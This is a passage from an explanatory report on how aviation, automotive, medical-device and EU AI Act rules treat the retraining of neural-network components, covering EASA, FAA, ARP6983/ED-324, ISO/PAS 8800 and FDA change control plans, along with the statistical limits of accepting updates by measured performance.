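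The draft also exempts the production of application data, which configures general-purpose software for a particular railway. A supplier would find it hard to justify classifying a network's weights as application data to avoid the "not recommended" grade, because the annex calls the result of training "trained software" and discusses it under software architecture.

The 2023 annex stated that only industries without rigorous software verification requirements were putting AI components into their products. The draft still lists the four unsolved problems but omits that sentence, which suggests a slight change of attitude.

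### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA began with guidance, which it plans to turn into rules. Its concept paper on machine learning sets out what the agency expects from applicants. The paper's second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them as a team (Level 2). These AI levels describe how much the system does by itself and are separate from software levels A to E.

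In 2026 EASA proposed a third issue and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3, for advanced automation in which the human user may not be present. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal sets out a general framework for Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

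In the meantime, EASA can set conditions for individual projects. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept only networks trained before installation on examples with known answers. It will not accept them in software at levels A or B. The three authors work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they know the certification process from the applicants' side and have an interest in making it easier.

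### Links through the data

Since engineers cannot link a requirement to particular weights, EASA asks for links through the data and the training process. The chain runs as follows:

1. The requirements state what the component must do and how well.
2. The operating domain describes the conditions in which it must do so, such as the weather, the light and the types of runway.
3. The data sets represent that domain. Engineers use separate sets to train the network, tune it and test it.
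4. A record of the training shows how a particular version of the network came from particular data.
5. A further record shows how engineers converted that version to run on the aircraft's computer.

With these links, an engineer who finds a fault in service can identify the version that caused it and the images used to train that version. If the network repeatedly makes errors on wet runways, for example, the engineer can check whether the training data included enough images of them.

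The links are less useful for deciding what a change affects. If engineers add 2,000 images of wet runways to the taxiing network's training set, the links show that the new network was trained on those images, but not whether the old results for dry runways still hold.

Structural coverage does not help either. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all its units to some degree. Measuring coverage again after retraining would therefore provide no new information.

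### Learned and learning systems at the FAA

The FAA started with individual applications. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in service. The FAA's first approvals are for learned systems.

Change impact analysis needs a baseline, and a learned system has one because engineers can store its weights, test that exact version and compare it with the next. A learning system's weights could change from one day to the next, so two aircraft delivered with the same network could soon have different weights. Engineers would then have no released version to which the old test results applied.

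Collins Aerospace took a learned system through the FAA's process. Its network suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose a level D function, where the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion. The company described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in an issue paper on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations.

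Retraining this network should be easier to check than retraining most others. The old algorithm can presumably still calculate a reference answer for any flight, so engineers could generate as many new tests as their computing time allows. A network that interprets camera images has no such reference, so people have to label each test image.

The Collins agreement applies to equipment that the FAA approves under Technical Standard Orders, which set minimum standards for particular kinds of aircraft equipment. Under the rules for such equipment, a design change is major if it requires a substantially complete new investigation of whether the equipment complies, and the manufacturer must then apply for a new authorisation. A retraining that invalidated every performance result might be major if the network were most of the product. If the network were one small function among many, the manufacturer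 could more easily argue that the change was minor.

### The unfinished joint standard

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to do for trained networks what DO-178C does for conventional software, so that a company can use the same evidence in both places.

The publication date of ARP6983 / ED-324 has slipped several times. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a target of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the target to the third quarter of 2026. In late October, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. EASA's proposed rules already refer to the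 draft, so further delays could affect them.

The first edition covers only networks that are trained on examples with known answers and stay fixed after training. It applies no higher than software level C. Its basic unit is the "machine learning constituent", made up of one or more trained models and the processing of their input and output data. Engineers assess the constituent as a whole, so they don't have to trace individual weights.

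According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the network installed in the aircraft. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for the finished system, including its typical error, its sensitivity to small input changes, its behaviour outside its operating domain and the completeness of its data. It also wants a statistical measure of confidence in the results.

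This emphasis is more useful for updates because a team can follow the same careful process twice and get two equally accurate networks that make different mistakes, as happened with the image classifiers trained from different random numbers. The process records would look equally good for both networks.

### What a retraining reopens in aviation

Conventional change impact analysis still applies to the parts around the network. If engineers change the development environment or the computer that runs the network, EASA expects them to analyse which objectives they must reassess.

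When the weights change, the draft methods imply roughly the following division for the taxiing network with its extra images of wet runways:

| Evidence | After the retraining |
|---|---|
| Requirements and operating domain | Still valid, if wet runways were already included |
| Old training and test data | Still valid, if the labels and camera are unchanged |
| New images | Need checks of their labels, quality and variety |
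| Accuracy and robustness of the network | Needs new tests across the whole domain |
| Conversion to the aircraft's computer | Needs to be repeated and checked |
| Software and hardware that run the network | Mostly still valid, if the network has the same size and structure |

Engineers can therefore keep much of the paperwork, but none of the old results on how well the network performs. The fifth row is easy to overlook. Engineers train networks on powerful computers and often simplify them for the aircraft, for example by rounding the weights. This step may reduce accuracy more for the new weights than it did for the old ones, so tests on the training computer are not enough.

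### Cars: ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It adds to ISO 26262, which deals mainly with faults, and to ISO 21448, which deals with functions that are unsafe even though nothing has broken. A trained network can be unsafe in the second way, for example if it classifies a pedestrian as a shadow while its code and computer are working correctly.

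Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers build an argument that the AI component is safe enough, with requirements for both its data and its behaviour. When tests or experience on the road reveal a weakness, they go back to the data or the design, then re-examine the argument. This process suits retraining better than one that treats development as finished at release. But it leaves the car maker to decide how much testing an update needs, and it gives engineers no way to work out which earlier results still hold for the new weights.

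The document is a "publicly available specification", which ISO uses for subjects that are not ready for a full international standard. Such a specification lasts three years, and ISO can extend it once, so ISO must convert this one into another kind of standard or withdraw it by the end of 2030.

Following ISO/PAS 8800 can also help car makers produce evidence for the assessment that UN Regulation 156 requires, but it does not by itself give them type approval.

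### Approval in advance for medical devices

The maker of an AI medical device in the United States normally needs a new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that wants to retrain its network every few months could therefore have to apply each time. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker does not need to apply again for later changes that follow the plan.

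FDA guidance from December 2024 divides the plan into three parts. The right-hand column shows what the train builder might write if railways had a similar arrangement.

| Part | What the maker describes | Possible entry for the door network |
|---|---|---|
| Planned modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Retrain the same network on new images from the same type of camera |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change | Test on 3,000 new images of blocked doorways, and keep the old weights if the network misses anyone |
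| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Fewer delays in snow, but a risk of new mistakes in dry weather |

Unlike a conventional change impact analysis, the impact assessment is written before the specific change is known. A Boeing engineer could analyse the new MCAS limit because it had already been set at 2.5 degrees, but a medical device maker writes its plan before the new weights exist. The maker can describe the general risks of retraining, but only the tests in the protocol can show whether a particular retraining went wrong. Approval in advance therefore means that the regulator does not have to review each update, but the maker still has to test each one.

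An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. It uses AI to help medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists take usable images of the heart. Its maker, Caption Health, included a predetermined change control plan in its application, almost three years before Congress wrote such plans into law. The FDA's rules for this type of software require a protocol that states how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The protocol must also include the metrics, acceptance criteria and analysis methods for testing smaller changes.

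The plan must keep the device within its intended use. Caption Health could not have used a plan for better heart images to start diagnosing tumours. The law also limits drift from one product to the next. If a company seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one, it must use the version of the existing device that the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

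The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Before selling such a system, the provider (normally the company that developed it) must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

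| Change | Planned in the first assessment? | Affects compliance or purpose? | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining that follows the plan | Yes | Does not matter | No |
| Unplanned retraining with no effect on compliance | No | No | No |
| Unplanned retraining that makes the system too inaccurate to comply | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unplanned use for a new purpose | No | Yes | Yes |

The Act extends this treatment to systems that keep learning after sale, which the FAA is not yet ready to approve. The provider's technical documentation must describe the planned changes and the measures that will keep the system compliant. A planned change that made the system unsafe would not count as a substantial modification, but the provider would still violate the Act's other requirements.

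The second row depends on the provider's judgement. The provider has to test the new version to know whether an unplanned retraining affected compliance, and it has a motive to conclude that nothing important changed. For many high-risk uses, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body needs to see the plan before the product goes on sale. The FDA, by contrast, reviews each plan before it takes effect.

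These rules do not apply directly to aircraft, cars or trains, which the Act leaves to their own legislation. That legislation must take account of the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The rule on planned changes is in a different part of the Act, so EASA does not have to adopt it.

### The case for limiting updates by measured performance

Under a predetermined plan, a retrained network can replace the old version if it passes tests that the company and the regulator agreed on beforehand. Engineers do not have to know which weights changed or what each one does. The usual alternative is to treat every retraining as a new product, which is slow enough to discourage useful corrections. For example, a door network that performs badly in snow may need an update before the winter is over.

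Agreeing on the tests beforehand also prevents engineers from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results, when they may be tempted to pick one that their network has already reached. The tests apply to the network that will be in service, which answers the FAA's complaint about relying too much on the development process.

A machine-learned component can get worse in several ways and still meet a performance threshold, so SAE International and EUROCAE go too far in calling safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

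One is a mistake in a small group. Suppose 50 of the ten thousand door images show wheelchair users. If the new network gets all 50 right, the 3/p rule shows with 95 percent confidence only that it misses fewer than 6 percent of them (3 ÷ 50). The network could miss one wheelchair user in 20 and still have an excellent overall score. The protocol therefore needs enough images of each group that matters, which requires someone to identify those groups.

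Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A network that misses one blocked doorway in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 images without a miss. If the builder trains 20 such networks and tests each on a fresh set of images, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Reusing the same test images every time would save money, but engineers would gradually learn which changes help on those images in particular. A sound protocol therefore keeps the test images away from the people who train the network, and either limits the number of attempts or requires more evidence after each failure.

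Small losses can add up as well. Suppose the plan lets each version be 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the one before, to allow for chance variation. A network that starts at 99.5 percent could fall to 98.5 percent after ten updates, tripling its error rate even though every update passed. EN 50716's rule on cumulative impact addresses the same problem in conventional software. The remedy is to compare every version, image by image, with the one the regulator originally approved.

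The most serious limit on relying on measured performance is that the failures that matter are rare. Testing alone cannot demonstrate the aviation target for catastrophic failures, but the targets for less severe failures are looser. A hazardous failure is allowed about once in 10 million flight hours, and a major one about once in 100,000. Regulators do not set such figures for software itself, but the figures indicate how much testing would be needed. By the 3/p rule, engineers would need 30 million hours without a failure to demonstrate the hazardous target. The major target would take only 300,000 hours, which a large fleet or a good simulator could accumulate for each update. The draft aviation standard goes no higher than level C, which covers software that can contribute to a major failure at worst. Above about that level, measured performance is no longer a practical substitute for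 understanding the change.
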